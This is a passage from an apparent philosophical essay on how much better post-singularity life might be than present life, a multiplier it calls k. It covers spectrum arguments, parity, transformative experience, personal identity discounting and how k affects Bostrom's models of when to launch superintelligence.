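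Other feelings can affect the choice. We may imagine ourselves trapped in the shell and bored, though the oyster is never bored. We may admire Haydn's symphonies, which matter to millions of listeners, but Crisp asks only which life would be better for the one living it. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that judgements about the value of the far future are especially open to bias, because neither experience nor theory constrains them. Judgements about a life lasting millions of years have the same problem.

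A defender of superiority could use smaller numbers. Suppose you have ten years left, and the angel offers to exchange them for 10,000 years as the oyster. Many people would still refuse, and we can at least relate 10,000 years to recorded history. But this only suggests that a human year is worth more than 1,000 oyster years. Refusing a few particular offers can't show that no number is enough, because that requires an argument about all lengths of time.

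So these intuitions support a large difference in value better than an infinite or lexical one. They still count as evidence, since we can't do ethics without intuitions, but they are least reliable when the numbers are largest.

### Fifty small steps

We could try to compare two such different lives through a series of small improvements. Suppose a person's life improves by 10 per cent when their back pain ends, by another 10 per cent when they no longer have to commute, and so on through better moods, sharper senses and deeper friendships. Each life is easy to compare with the one before. After fifty such improvements, k is 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117.

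This is a good reply to someone who says that the two lives are simply too different to compare. If we can compare each pair of neighbours, and each improvement really is 10 per cent, the ratio between the first life and the last follows by multiplication. But, as with the doublings of capacity earlier, the size of k depends heavily on what happens to the later steps:

| Size of each improvement | k after 50 improvements | k after any number |
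|---|---|---|
| 10% of the life just before it | 117 | no limit |
| 10% of the original life | 6 | no limit |
| 10%, then 5%, 3.3%, 2.5% and so on (10% divided by the number of the step) | 1.56 | no limit |
| 10%, then 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on (halving each time) | 1.21 | just over 1.21 |

In the last row, every improvement makes life better, but k never passes about 1.21. Even if the first improvement doubled the quality of life and each later one was half as large, in percentage terms, as the one before, k would stay below 4.8. The improvements in the third row also shrink, but there k can grow without limit. It takes about six billion improvements to reach 10.

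Anyone who infers a huge k from a long series of imagined improvements assumes that the fiftieth is still worth 10 per cent, which we can't know from the value of ending back pain.

### The same chain in reverse

Philosophers use a similar chain, known as a spectrum argument, against lexical superiority. Suppose each year of the Century of Ecstasy is worth 100 points and each drab year is worth 1. A life of 1,000 years at 99 points seems better than the Century, since 900 more years surely make up for a 1 per cent loss of quality. A life of 10,000 years at 98 points seems better again. After 99 such steps, the person lives for 10¹⁰¹ years at 1 point. If each life is better than the one before, this final life is better than the Century of Ecstasy.

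The argument also works only if "better than" is transitive, meaning that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Anyone who accepts transitivity and still prefers the Century to a drab life of any length has to reject at least one of the steps.

Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove a general version. If one good is superior to another, even weakly, and a chain of slight worsenings connects them, then some good in the chain is weakly superior to the next, meaning that enough of it is better than any amount of the next, though the two barely differ.

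Their result applies to a singularity. Suppose people reach the new life through a thousand small upgrades to their minds and bodies, and the final life is superior to the present one. Then, for at least one upgrade, enough years with it must be better than any number of years without it, which is hard to believe of a small upgrade. Parfit sees the same problem for his own view. Haydn is nearly as good as Mozart, other music is nearly as good as Haydn, and so on down to muzak, even though Mozart and muzak may seem to belong to different categories.

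### How defenders of superiority reply

The most developed reply is that superiority doesn't require a large difference between neighbours. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that it can arise when extra amounts of a good add less and less. In a simple model, the first year at a given quality is worth its full points, and each later year at that quality is worth 1 per cent less than the year before. A life of drab years is worth 1 + 0.99 + 0.98 and so on, which never reaches 100, while one year of ecstasy is worth 100. So a single year of ecstasy is better than any number of drab years, even though k for a single year is 100.

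The levels 99 and 100 are neighbours in the chain. The total for a life at 99 points never reaches 9,900, however long the life lasts, but 459 years at 100 points are enough to pass it. So 459 years at 100 points are better than any number at 99, as the proof requires. The gap is still modest, because two years at 99 points are better than one year at 100. *Millian Superiorities*, the 2005 paper where Arrhenius and Rabinowicz first gave these results, describes such breaks as unavoidable but less drastic than other philosophers had thought.

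This matters for k because a superior life need not be infinitely better, though many people assume it must be. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz find this assumption in the work of the philosopher Jonathan Riley, who thinks a higher pleasure must be worth either a fixed number of units of a lower one or infinitely many. In the model above, it is worth neither. Someone could therefore say both that a year after the singularity is 100 times as good as a year now and that no number of present years would make up for losing it.

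In this model, two years at 99 points are better than one at 100, yet a person with 459 years at 100 points would be slightly worse off after exchanging each of them for two at 99. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz accept that anyone who holds this kind of view must give up what they call independence, the principle that replacing part of a life with something better always makes the whole at least as good.

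Parfit and Griffin would probably also reject the model because they don't think drab years lose value as they accumulate. Griffin writes that the lesser values can stay constant and still fail to add up to the greater one, and Crisp's oyster never enjoys itself any less. But if every year adds the same amount on the same scale, the total must eventually pass any finite limit. Parfit and Griffin therefore have to say that the two kinds of value don't add up on one scale, which brings back the problem of where in the chain one kind ends and the other begins.

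Parfit thought that if we reject a step, it should be one near the top. Losing Mozart's music might be a change for the worse even if it brought great benefits, but nobody could say the same about losing a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*. His claim was about the value of whole worlds, and he admitted that it sometimes seemed "crazy" to him.

Another reply is that there is no sharp break because the boundary is vague. The argument then resembles the heap puzzle, in which removing one grain of sand never stops a heap from being a heap. Parfit denies that his own chain, which concerns populations, is like this, because each of its steps makes things better, whereas each step in the heap puzzle is supposed to make no difference. But someone could still say that each claim of "better" is only almost true. In one logic that allows degrees of truth, the shortfalls add up, so if each of 99 claims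 is 99 per cent true, the conclusion may be only 1 per cent true.

Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, who devised early versions of the spectrum argument, draw the more radical conclusion that "better than" is not transitive. If they are right, we can't multiply the ratios along a chain of improvements either, and the k of 117 has no more support than the claim that the Century is superior.

The reply based on diminishing value seems the best of these, because it explains how superiority could arise from small differences. But the kind of superiority it defends is compatible with a finite k. Only a stricter kind, in which present goods merely break ties, rules out a finite k, and the spectrum argument is a strong reason to doubt that stricter kind.

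### Parity

The two lives may be comparable even if neither is better and they aren't equal. Suppose Maya is a village doctor with a close family. After the singularity she could live among new kinds of art and feel far more joy, but nobody would depend on her. She thinks carefully about a year of each life and concludes that neither is better.

If Maya's present life and the new life were equally good, any small improvement to one would make it better than the other. An extra week of holiday each year would improve her present life, but she still couldn't say that the improved life was better than the new one. So the two original lives can't be equally good. Philosophers call this the small-improvement argument.

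One explanation is that the lives are incomparable. Ruth Chang's *The Possibility of Parity* (2002) argues for another, which she calls parity. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo. Neither seems more creative, and they don't seem equal either, because a slightly more creative Mozart still wouldn't seem more creative than Michelangelo. But Mozart was clearly more creative than a very bad sculptor, so we can compare people across the two arts. Chang then describes a series of sculptors, each slightly more creative than the last, leading from the bad one to Michelangelo. She thinks such a small difference could not make a comparable pair incomparable, so Mozart must be comparable with Michelangelo. Since neither is more creative and they aren't equal, she proposes parity as a fourth relation, alongside better, worse and equal.

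A sceptic can say that Maya doesn't know which life is better, which is quite possible, especially as she has lived only one of them. If so, k has an exact value that she can't discover. Broome prefers to explain such cases by vagueness. He thinks there may be no fact about which of two lives is better, just as there may be no fact about whether a man with thinning hair is bald. Chang's argument also relies on small steps, so anyone who thinks comparability can fade gradually along a chain will not accept it.

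For k, the choice between parity and vagueness makes little practical difference, because on both views no single number is correct.

### A range instead of a number

A range might do instead. Suppose well-being has two parts, pleasure and achievement, and each is worth 1 in a year of Maya's present life. In the new life her pleasure rises to 4 and her achievement falls to 0.25. If we give pleasure a weight of w and achievement the rest, then

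k = 4w + 0.25(1 − w).

Suppose no exact weight is correct, but any weight from 0.1 to 0.8 is reasonable. Then k runs from about 0.6 to 3.3. The new life is better on some of these weights and worse on others, so neither life is better overall. An extra holiday that made her present life 2 per cent better would barely move the range, so it wouldn't settle which is better.

If her pleasure rose to 40 instead, k would range from about 4 to 32. The new life would then be better on every reasonable weight, but people couldn't say whether one year of it was worth 5 present years or 30. This seems likely if the singularity goes well.

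A range of 4 to 32 for k is enough to settle a choice that depends on whether k is above 2 or above 50, but not one that depends on whether k is above 10. Taking the midpoint, 18, would be a mistake, because the range is not a set of guesses about a single true value, and 18 is no more correct than 6 or 30.

We also can't compare two lives by their ranges alone. If a further improvement made the new life 10 per cent better, its range would be about 4.6 to 35, which overlaps almost completely with the range before the improvement, even though the improved life is better at every weight. To see this, we have to compare the lives one weight at a time, so we need to keep the weights as well as the ends of the range. The ends are also uncertain, since nobody can say why a weight of 0.1 is reasonable and 0.09 is not.

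Moorhouse and MacAskill set aside views on which some options are incomparable, but they mention work by the philosopher Erik Carlson showing that some of these views still allow measurement on a ratio scale. So some ratios can be meaningful even if a few lives can't be compared. "Ten times better" could be exact for a life that improved in only one respect, such as freedom from pain, but inexact for one that gained joy and lost purpose.

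The view that the two kinds of life cannot be compared at all, which would rule out even a range for how much better the new one could be, is difficult to defend. Almost anyone can say that a happy year after the singularity would be better than a year of torture now. If we can compare the new life with a terrible present one, we can presumably also compare it with one that is merely poor.

### Is there a ceiling within one life?

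There may be a limit on how good a single year of a person's life can be, which would cap k. There may also be a limit on how much all of a person's years can add up to, but this doesn't cap k. If a lifetime can't be worth more than 1,000 present years, k could still be 500, though the person would reach the limit after two years.

The oyster and the Drab Eternity give the first reason to think that the value of a whole life has a limit. If the total value of drab years approaches a ceiling, Haydn's life can be better than the oyster's however long the oyster lives. A ceiling would also explain why people refuse some extreme gambles. Suppose someone can have 1,000 wonderful years for certain, or a one-in-100,000 chance of a life 200,000 times as good, with immediate death otherwise. On a scale without a ceiling, the gamble is worth twice as much on average, yet hardly anyone would take it.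 But caution about risk would explain that too, unless Bernoulli's hypothesis is true and choices between such gambles measure how good the lives are.

One objection to a ceiling on how good a lifetime can be is that it seems arbitrary for a day to be worth less because many good days came before it. Suppose two people spend tomorrow in the same way and enjoy it equally. One is 30, and the other is 30,000 but has forgotten everything except the last 30 years. If the ceiling is low, tomorrow is worth almost nothing to the older person. They would also lose almost nothing by dying tonight, even with another 30,000 happy years ahead of them. This is at least as hard to accept as the conclusion that a long enough oyster's life is better than a human's.

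Bad experiences create a further problem if joy can add only a limited amount to a life's value but trouble can subtract from it without limit. Moorhouse and MacAskill discuss this problem for the value of whole futures, but it also arises within a very long life. Suppose every year contains 10 units of joy and 0.1 units of trouble, and joy can add no more than 1,000 units over the whole life. After 10,000 years the troubles also come to 1,000, so the life has a total value of zero. After 20,000 years its value is −1,000, although each year contained 100 times as much joy as trouble.

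We could instead subtract the troubles from the joys first and apply the ceiling to the result. This solves the problem with the happy life but misvalues other lives. A life with a million units of joy and a million of agony would be worth zero. Adding 1,000 units of joy could make it almost as good as the best possible life, despite the agony. Moorhouse and MacAskill find a similar jump in the value of whole futures implausible.

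The case against a ceiling on how good a whole life can be therefore seems somewhat stronger, at least if well-being consists of experiences. If it also includes achievement, the shape of the whole life may matter, and a ceiling is more plausible. A person who has finished their life's work may not find a second one as important.

Whether there is a limit to how good a single year can be depends more on facts about minds than on ethics. For a hedonist, k presumably has some limit as long as people keep human brains, though rebuilt minds might raise it. Broad reports that McTaggart thought most good things add less and less value beyond a certain intensity, but that love is an exception. If McTaggart was right, a very large k would depend largely on how deeply people could love each other.

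## Who can judge, and whether the gain would belong to people alive now

McTaggart's claim about love is hard to check because nobody has loved more deeply than a human can. Every large estimate of k has the same problem, since the people making it have lived only one of the two lives being compared. And if reaching the other life changed them enough, the person who gained might no longer be them.

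### Mill's competent judges

John Stuart Mill thought that people who had enjoyed both of two pleasures should judge which was better. 1000-Word Philosophy's *John Stuart Mill on The Good Life* (2020) explains that Mill added quality to Bentham's measures of intensity and duration, and held that a pleasure has higher quality if such people clearly prefer it. In the extract from Mill in MIT Open Learning Library's *Reading for Lecture 2*, the judges must be equally capable of enjoying both pleasures. They must also prefer the higher one even when it brings more discontent, and refuse to give it up "for any quantity" of the lower one.

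Nobody alive can judge post-singularity life in this way. People who lived through the change would remember both lives, but they might no longer be able to enjoy the old one. A mind that can follow forty melodies at once might find a folk song as dull as most adults find peekaboo, but its boredom would be weak evidence about how good the song is for us.

Mill's own example has a similar weakness. He wrote that few people would agree to become one of the lower animals, even if promised all of a beast's pleasures. But none of those people has lived as an animal. Their refusal shows that human life looks better to humans. Many humans would also refuse to become posthuman, and if refusing to become an animal is evidence about which life is better, then so is refusing to become posthuman.

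Some people can judge parts of the gain because they have lived both with and without them, such as someone who has recovered from depression or someone who grew up hungry and is now comfortable. Mill's test would show only which life they prefer, but we could also ask how many years of the old life they would swap for one year of the new. For comfortable people, though, these familiar improvements imply a fairly small k. The largest values of k depend on emotions and abilities that nobody has had, so nobody can judge those gains.

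### Choosing a life that nobody can imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that inexperience can leave us unable to assign even a rough value to an experience we haven't had. *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting* (Paul 2015) applies this to having a first child. Paul compares a prospective parent to Mary, the scientist in Frank Jackson's thought experiment who knows everything about the physics of colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. Mary can't know what seeing red is like until she sees it, so she doesn't know whether it will delight or terrify her.

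Paul calls an experience epistemically transformative if a person can learn what it is like only by having it. It is personally transformative if it changes what it is like to be that person, perhaps by replacing their core preferences. For most people, she thinks, parenthood does both. Her argument is roughly this:

1. People choose whether to have a child by comparing what each life would be like for them.
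2. They can't know what life as a parent is like until they are parents.
3. So they have no rational basis for giving that life a value, even an approximate one.
4. Decision theory needs such values, so it can't tell them which life to choose.

Describing the possible outcomes doesn't tell us how good or bad each would be. In Paul's example, someone who has never tasted Vegemite, the Australian spread, can list "delicious" and "disgusting" as possible outcomes but doesn't know how intense either would be. Similarly, we can call life after a singularity "blissful" without knowing whether it would be three times as good as ours or 300 times. More cautious decision rules, such as choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad, don't help either, because they still require us to value the outcomes.

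Changing preferences make it even harder to judge whether a new life would be better. Paul (2014), in *Transformative Experience*, imagines a single chance to become a vampire. All your friends and relatives have already done it and say it is the best thing ever, but perhaps they like it only because it changed what they like. A review of the book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* quotes her calling the problem "doubly serious" for this reason.

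Maya, the village doctor in the example about parity, would have four times as much pleasure in the new life and a quarter of the achievement. Suppose she now weights pleasure at 0.2 and achievement at 0.8, and a year of the new life would reverse these weights. Then k is 1 by her present preferences and 3.25 by her later ones. A hedonist can ignore the change in what she wants, but still needs to know how intense the new pleasures would be. On a desire theory, k has two values, and we need a reason to prefer one.

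### Three ways to recover a number

Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa (2015), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, reply that a person can estimate the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. In their main example, thousands of people have entered a "Mystery Closet" at a funfair, and every one of them had an experience that was new to them and greatly valued it. Mary has good reason to go in, even though she can't imagine what happens inside.

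Mixed testimony can also be useful. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science repeats a description of durian, a strong-smelling fruit, as something people "either love or despise", and says that description can't tell you how you would value it. Dougherty and colleagues take a simpler case where half the people who try durian quite like it and half find it slightly nauseating. They think someone deciding whether to try it should give each outcome a 50 per cent chance, and that the choice can depend on how she feels about risk.

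They describe two further kinds of evidence. We can watch how others behave (a dog racing along a beach is obviously happy), and we can compare a new experience with similar ones (someone who hates every salty, savoury food will probably hate Vegemite). Only comparison is available today for judging post-singularity life. It works quite well for a life without back pain and badly for an emotion unlike any we have.

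Suppose 100 volunteers go first, and say on average that a year of the new life is worth eight of the old. This would be far better evidence than anything we have now, but volunteers are probably keener on change than most people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes Sarah Moss's argument that you can't rely on such averages unless you can rule out being an exception. The new life might also change what the volunteers value, as becoming a vampire would. It would help if some of them could return to their old minds after a year and still remember the new life. They would then come fairly close to being Mill's judges, who know both lives, if an ordinary brain could remember extraordinary joy.

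Paul's own solution is to base the choice on whether you want to discover what the new life is like and who you would become. This can make it rational to go ahead, but it gives no value for k, because a terrible life would be just as much of a discovery. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a related objection from the philosopher Agnes Callard, that someone who wants revelation for its own sake has no way to value one revelation above another.

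Other general features are more informative. If you knew that the new life would keep everything you now value and only remove pain, you could be confident that k was above 1. Someone whose present life is unbearable may also have good reason to choose a life they can't imagine. But such considerations show only whether the new life would be better, or at most a minimum for how much better.

We could also ask what a person would prefer if they fully understood both lives. This idealised preference would give k a definite meaning, much as Moorhouse and MacAskill rely on a better-informed judge to define the best feasible future. But the person might have to feel posthuman joy to understand it fully, and feeling it could change their preferences, so we would again have to decide which preferences count.

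The philosopher Richard Pettigrew suggests combining the preferences of a person's past, present and future selves in a weighted average. If Maya's present and later preferences count equally, her k is about 2.1. If we weight them by time, with 40 years for the present self and 1,400 for the later one, k is about 3.2. Paul objects that this treats Maya's future selves as other people and assumes that we can put their preferences on one scale. The method does give a number, but that number depends largely on the weights we choose.

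### The reversal test

People may also doubt that life could be much better because they are attached to the life they have. Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, call an irrational preference for things as they are "status quo bias". They cite a survey of Californian electricity customers, some of whom had a much more reliable supply than others. Of those with the reliable supply, 60.2 per cent preferred to keep it and 5.7 per cent wanted the cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with the unreliable supply, 58.3 per cent preferred to keep it and 5.8 per cent wanted the reliable one.

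Bostrom and Ord's test applies when someone thinks that more of some quality, such as intelligence, would make things worse overall. If that person thinks less of it would also make things worse, they need to explain why the present level happens to be the best one. If they can't, we have reason to suspect bias. Bostrom and Ord apply the test to a report by the US President's Council on Bioethics, which worried about much longer lives but didn't want shorter ones either.

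We can do the same with k. Suppose someone says that a greater capacity for joy or understanding would add nothing to their life. Most people would mind very much if they lost half of the capacity they have. It would be a strange coincidence if further increases stopped adding value exactly where the human range ends.

Sometimes there is a good reason to leave a human trait as it is. Evolution has probably given us hearts of about the right size for our bodies. Making everyone four inches taller would bring no obvious benefit and would require taller doorways. But evolution selected for leaving descendants, which is a poor guide to how much joy is good for us.

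Bostrom and Ord also have a "double" version, which begins with a poison in the water that slightly damages everyone's brain. People take a permanent treatment that raises their intelligence just enough to make up for it. Years later the poison starts to disappear, so everyone will become cleverer than they were before the poison. Hardly anyone would want to add more poison to prevent this, so it seems people should also have welcomed the treatment if there had never been any poison.

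The test can make a k of exactly 1 look suspicious, but it can't support a k of 10. If halving someone's capacity for joy would reduce the value of their life from 1 to 0.7, doubling that capacity might raise the value to 1.3 or to only 1.02, and the test is consistent with both. Bostrom and Ord say in a footnote that the test also gets weaker as the change gets larger, because a wide range of values is more likely than a narrow one to contain a best point. Repeating the poison story many times would produce a very large change in small steps, but we still wouldn't know how much each step was worth.

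A variation could give a rough measure of people's attachment. Suppose a person would swap ten years of their present life for seven of the new one, which implies a k of about 1.4. Asked to imagine that they already live the new life, they say they would need 50 present years to give up ten new ones, which implies a k of 5. The two lives are the same in both questions, so at least one answer must depend on where the person starts. But attachment needn't be an error. Bostrom and Ord admit that students who refuse to exchange a free mug for chocolate may simply have become fond of the mug, and Maya may have a better reason to be attached to her patients.

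### Whether the better life would be yours

Even if we knew that k was 10, you could still wonder whether the person enjoying that life would be you. That person might remember your childhood but have a different character and different ambitions, and think much faster than you do.

One approach, from Parfit (1984), depends on two kinds of psychological relation. Connectedness comes in degrees and consists of direct links, such as remembering an earlier experience, carrying out an earlier plan or keeping a trait. Continuity requires only an unbroken chain of strong links. A woman of 80 may have few direct links to herself at 10, but each year of her life has strong links to the next, so she is continuous with the child.

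Parfit also imagines a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit a fortune and fears it will corrupt him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts what he asks of his wife if he loses his ideals: "I want you to think that I cease to exist". He expects the later man to have his body and memories but doesn't regard that man's comfort as a gain for himself.

*Stacking Time-Relative Interests* (2019) summarises the philosopher Jeff McMahan's view that the strength of your present interest in a future life depends on how closely your mind now is related to your mind then. McMahan calls this a time-relative interest. An early embryo has no psychology, so it has no such interest in the life ahead of it, and a newborn has a slight one. An adult normally has a strong interest in their life next year, but might have a much weaker one in life as a posthuman.

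Nicholas Agar gives the most direct warning against radical enhancement. The jacket of his book *Humanity's End* says that the most dramatic ways of enhancing our minds "could in fact kill us". He also argues that the value of experiences is relative to one's species, and that this gives people a strong reason to remain human. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, his later book *Truly Human Enhancement* compares radical change to the film *Invasion of the Body Snatchers*, in which aliens take over sleeping people, who keep all their memories but now identify completely with the aliens' values.

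These two arguments affect different numbers. If you wouldn't survive, or would survive only in part, the new life might be ten times as good and still benefit you little. If value is relative to a species, k itself may be lower by human standards. Someone could accept either argument without the other. Agar's comparison depends on the new values being alien. A successful singularity might instead let people keep their values and act on them better.

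### Discounting k

Suppose a year of the new life has a k of 10, but your psychological connection to the person living it is only a fifth as strong as your connection to your ordinary future self. On McMahan's view we multiply the two:

10 × 1/5 = 2.

A year of that life is worth two years of your present life to you as you choose now, though the person living it still gets the full 10. If k were 5, the same discount would leave you with no gain, and if k were 2, you would do better to stay as you are. If Agar persuaded you that the new life was only three times as good by human standards, a year of it would be worth 0.6 years of your present life to you.

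The fifth has to be a comparison, because people also change without enhancement. If your connection to your ordinary self in 20 years would be 0.6, and your connection to an enhanced self at that time 0.2, the discount factor is 0.2/0.6, or one third, and the new life is worth about 3.3.

People do seem to discount in roughly this way. *Psychological Connectedness and Intertemporal Choice* reports that people who said they felt more closely connected to their later selves discounted future benefits less, whether the benefit was money or good days at work. This doesn't show that the discount is reasonable, and nobody has measured how connected a person would be to a posthuman, so the fifth is just an illustration.

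The kind of change probably matters as much as the amount. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports studies in which people thought moral character and personality were the most central parts of a self, and unwanted changes were more drastic than welcome ones. The gain from a cure for depression or a sharper memory might therefore need little discount, while the gain from new values might need a large one, even if they made the person much happier.

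### Gradual change and growing up

The transition might take decades, with each year's changes no larger than those people already live through. Long relationships can change people this gradually. After 30 years of marriage, a person may have become someone they could not have imagined when they married.

If continuity is what matters, gradual change solves the problem completely, because each stage of your life is continuous with the one before. If direct connections matter, the final self is just as distant as after a sudden change, but you also get many good years while you are still close to your present self. Suppose k rises evenly from 1 to 10 over 50 years, while your connection falls evenly from full strength to a fifth. The discounted value of a year rises to about 3.3 after 28 years and then falls to 2. The average is about 2.7, compared with 2 if you make the whole change at once.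 So a person who discounts this way could prefer a slow transition even though it delays the best years.

Children's minds change enormously as they grow up, and we don't think this is bad for them. Bostrom and Ord suggest that it might likewise be good for adults to keep growing intellectually, even if they eventually become rather different people.

This reply works well against the claim that radical change is as bad as death, but less well against the claim that such change is a reason to discount the gain. McMahan's view already implies that a newborn has only a weak interest in its adult life, even though that life may be very good for the adult. Children also have few settled commitments, so they have far less to lose than a woman of 50 who stops caring about the marriage and medical practice she has spent her life on.

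### Which theories allow the discount

A theory of identity determines when a future person is you, and a theory of prudence determines how much you should care about that person's life. On the traditional self-interest theory, all parts of your life matter equally. Parfit writes that every plausible version lets us discount the future for uncertainty, "but not for mere remoteness". So if the enhanced person is you, you should count the whole 10. The table combines this theory of prudence with three views of survival, and adds McMahan's view for comparison.

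| What matters | Value to you now of a year at k = 10 |
|---|---|
| The same living body | 10, or 0 if your mind moves to a computer |
| An unbroken psychological chain | 10 if the chain holds, 0 if it breaks |
| Keeping your core values | 10 if you keep them, 0 if you lose them |
| The strength of direct psychological connections | 2, if the connection is a fifth as strong |

The zeros would apply however large k was. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the same point in an argument about Pascal's wager, the claim that trying to believe in God is worthwhile for the chance of infinite happiness. If faith would turn an unbeliever into a different person, even infinite happiness for the believer would not benefit the unbeliever.

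Someone who rejects degrees of connection could still arrive at a value of 2. If they think there is only a 20 per cent chance that the enhanced person would be them, the expected value is 0.2 × 10 = 2. The self-interest theory allows this discount because it reflects ordinary uncertainty about which theory of identity is true.

The main objection to discounting by connection is that it seems to excuse imprudence. A smoker of 20 who feels little connection to himself at 70 would have little reason to stop. Most people would say he is making a mistake, and that the old man's illness will be his own. A defender of the discount could reply that smoking is still wrong because it harms the old man, much as it would be wrong to make another person ill, but this makes the old man seem like someone else.

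The discount would also reduce the value of long life. If connections faded by 3 per cent a year, the effect would match that of Bostrom's 3 per cent discount rate, and most of the years in a 1,400-year life would count for almost nothing. A person of 40 might then have a strong interest in a wonderful next decade and almost none in the year 3000. But when the year 3000 came, they would have a strong interest in the decade after it. Counting the interests people will have later, as well as those they have when they choose, would remove much of the discount.

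It also matters whether we count only people who already exist. On this person-affecting view, turning present people into different people with better lives may not benefit anyone whose interests count. Bostrom and Ord acknowledge that very large enhancements are "more problematic" on this view. Someone who cares about well-being no matter who has it doesn't need the discount, and would value a year at k = 10 at the full 10 even if the person living it isn't anyone alive now.

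## What the multiplier changes in decisions about superintelligence

The size of the multiplier k matters most to people deciding whether and when to build superintelligence. Bostrom's paper on launch timing uses k more explicitly than any other work. In his models, raising k from 1 to 2 can change the best choice from waiting decades to launching immediately, while raising it from 10 to 10,000 changes almost nothing.

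### Now or never

His simplest model has two options. People can launch superintelligence now, with some risk that everyone dies at once, or never launch it. Launching raises the number of QALYs that people alive today can expect if the risk is below

1 − (q₀ × m₁) ÷ (q₁ × m₀).

q₀ is the quality of a year of life now and q₁ the quality of a year after a successful launch, so q₁ ÷ q₀ is k. The yearly risk of death is m₀ now and m₁ after a success. Bostrom sets m₀ at 1/40 and m₁ at 1/1,400, which give life expectancies of 40 and 1,400 years. In his pessimistic case m₁ is 1/60. The formula divides the life people already have by the life they could gain and subtracts the result from 1. The last row of the table adds a 3 per cent discount rate to both risks of death.

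| Life expectancy after a success | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
| 60 years | 33% | 67% | 93% |
| 1,400 years, discounted at 3% a year | 44% | 72% | 94% |

In the first row, the extra years alone make the new life worth 35 times the present one, so raising k from 1 to 10 changes the decision only for people who put the risk between 97.1 and 99.7 per cent. With a life expectancy of 60 years, the new life is only one and a half times as long as the present one, so most of the gain has to come from quality. Anyone who puts the risk between 33 and 93 per cent then needs to know k before they can choose. Discounting has a similar effect because it makes the later centuries count for very little.

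### How long to wait

People could also launch superintelligence later. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the risk by a fixed percentage each year, but some people die waiting.

Suppose k is 2, the discount rate is 3 per cent and research cuts the risk by a tenth each year. A successful launch is then worth about 65.1 discounted QALYs to an average person. If the risk today is 30 per cent, launching now is worth 0.7 × 65.1, or 45.6. After a year the risk is 27 per cent and a launch is worth 47.5. The chance of dying during that year and the discount for the delay reduce this to 45.0. The year of ordinary life adds almost 1, for a total of 46.0, so waiting is slightly better. If today's risk is only 20 per cent, launching now is worth 52.1 and waiting a year is worth 51.5, so launching now is better.

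The break-even risk is about 25 per cent. Bostrom's Appendix C gives the general formula:

p* = B(C − A) ÷ (C(B + r)).

- A is the discounted value of carrying on with present life, q₀ ÷ (m₀ + ρ), where ρ is the discount rate.
- C is the discounted value of life after a success, q₁ ÷ (m₁ + ρ).
- B is m₀ + ρ, the rate at which waiting reduces the value of the prize.
- r is the rate at which research reduces the risk (0.105 for a fall of 10 per cent a year).

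If the risk is below p*, people should launch at once. The formula is easier to understand as a product:

p* = (1 − A ÷ C) × B ÷ (B + r).

The first part is the now-or-never limit, which is 72 per cent for a k of 2 with discounting. The second part is the loss from waiting divided by the progress that waiting allows, which is 0.055 ÷ 0.160, or about 0.34. Multiplying the two parts gives 0.72 × 0.34, or about 0.25.

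Only the first part contains k, and it can never exceed 1, so p* stays below 34 per cent in this example however good the new life is. At a risk of 40 per cent, people should wait whether k is 10 or a billion. Bostrom calls this saturation. Making the new life better raises the value of launching today and the value of launching next year by the same proportion. Once the new life is much better than present life, the only remaining issue is how to maximise the chance of getting it.

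The table gives the risk below which an immediate launch is best, with 3 per cent discounting.

| Yearly fall in risk | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 10 | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 61% | 80% | 85% |
| 10% | 15% | 25% | 32% | 34% |
| 50% | 3% | 5% | 7% | 7% |

If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 10 per cent a year, Bostrom's best waiting times are 11.3 years for a k of 1, 6.7 years for a k of 2 and 4.1 years for a k of 10. Even for an infinite k, the best wait is about 3.6 years. If the risk falls by only 1 per cent a year, the best wait is 29 years for a k of 1, but for a k of 2 the best choice is to launch immediately. Knowing whether k is 1.1 or 2 is far more useful for this decision than knowing whether it is 10 or 1,000.

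### Why impatience can favour haste

In Bostrom's model, caring less about the distant future makes a person more cautious about superintelligence when k is 1, since most of the extra years are far away. The effect reverses when k is large enough.

If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year and there is no discounting, p* is between 18.6 and 19.2 per cent for every k of 1 or more. A discount rate of 3 per cent lowers p* to 15 per cent when k is 1, but raises it to 25 per cent when k is 2 and 32 per cent when k is 10. With these numbers, discounting raises p* only when k is above about 1.23.

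Discounting reduces the value of the centuries at the end of a long life, which is a reason to protect the life people already have. It also makes any delay to something good matter more. If the multiplier k is 1, the next ten years of present life are as good as the first ten years of the new life, so an impatient person doesn't mind having the present ones first. If k is 10, an impatient person minds waiting a lot, because each year of waiting replaces a year worth 10 with a year worth 1.

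### Concave utility and bursts of progress

The best wait is longer with Bostrom's power curve (exponent 0.74), on which each extra QALY adds less than the one before. If k is 2 and the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rises from 6.7 to 8.4 years, by which time the risk is about 21 per cent. With his exponential curve, it is 7.4 years.

On the power curve, p* still levels off as k grows, but at a maximum of about 28 per cent instead of 34. When the prize is enormous, losing 5.5 per cent of it each year reduces utility by only about 4 per cent a year, so waiting does less harm.

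Bostrom's more detailed models keep k at 2 and let the speed of safety research vary. He expects a burst of progress once researchers can study the finished system instead of its weaker predecessors. In one scenario, the risk falls at a rate of 70 per cent a year for about four months, then 25 per cent for a year, then 5 per cent for five years. If the risk starts at 50 per cent, the best launch date is 1.3 years after the system exists, when the fast progress ends. Without the power curve, the formula for p* gives the same date if k is 2 or 10, and a wait of about 3.9 years if k is 1. Bostrom calls the strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should build the system quickly and then pause before launching it.

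### If medicine ends ageing first

People might also get very long lives without superintelligence, and then the only reason to launch it would be the improvement in quality of life that k measures. If ordinary medicine had already raised life expectancy to 1,400 years, the now-or-never limit would be 1 − 1/k, the same as in the standard gamble. If k were 1, the limit would be zero, because these people would gain nothing from a launch.

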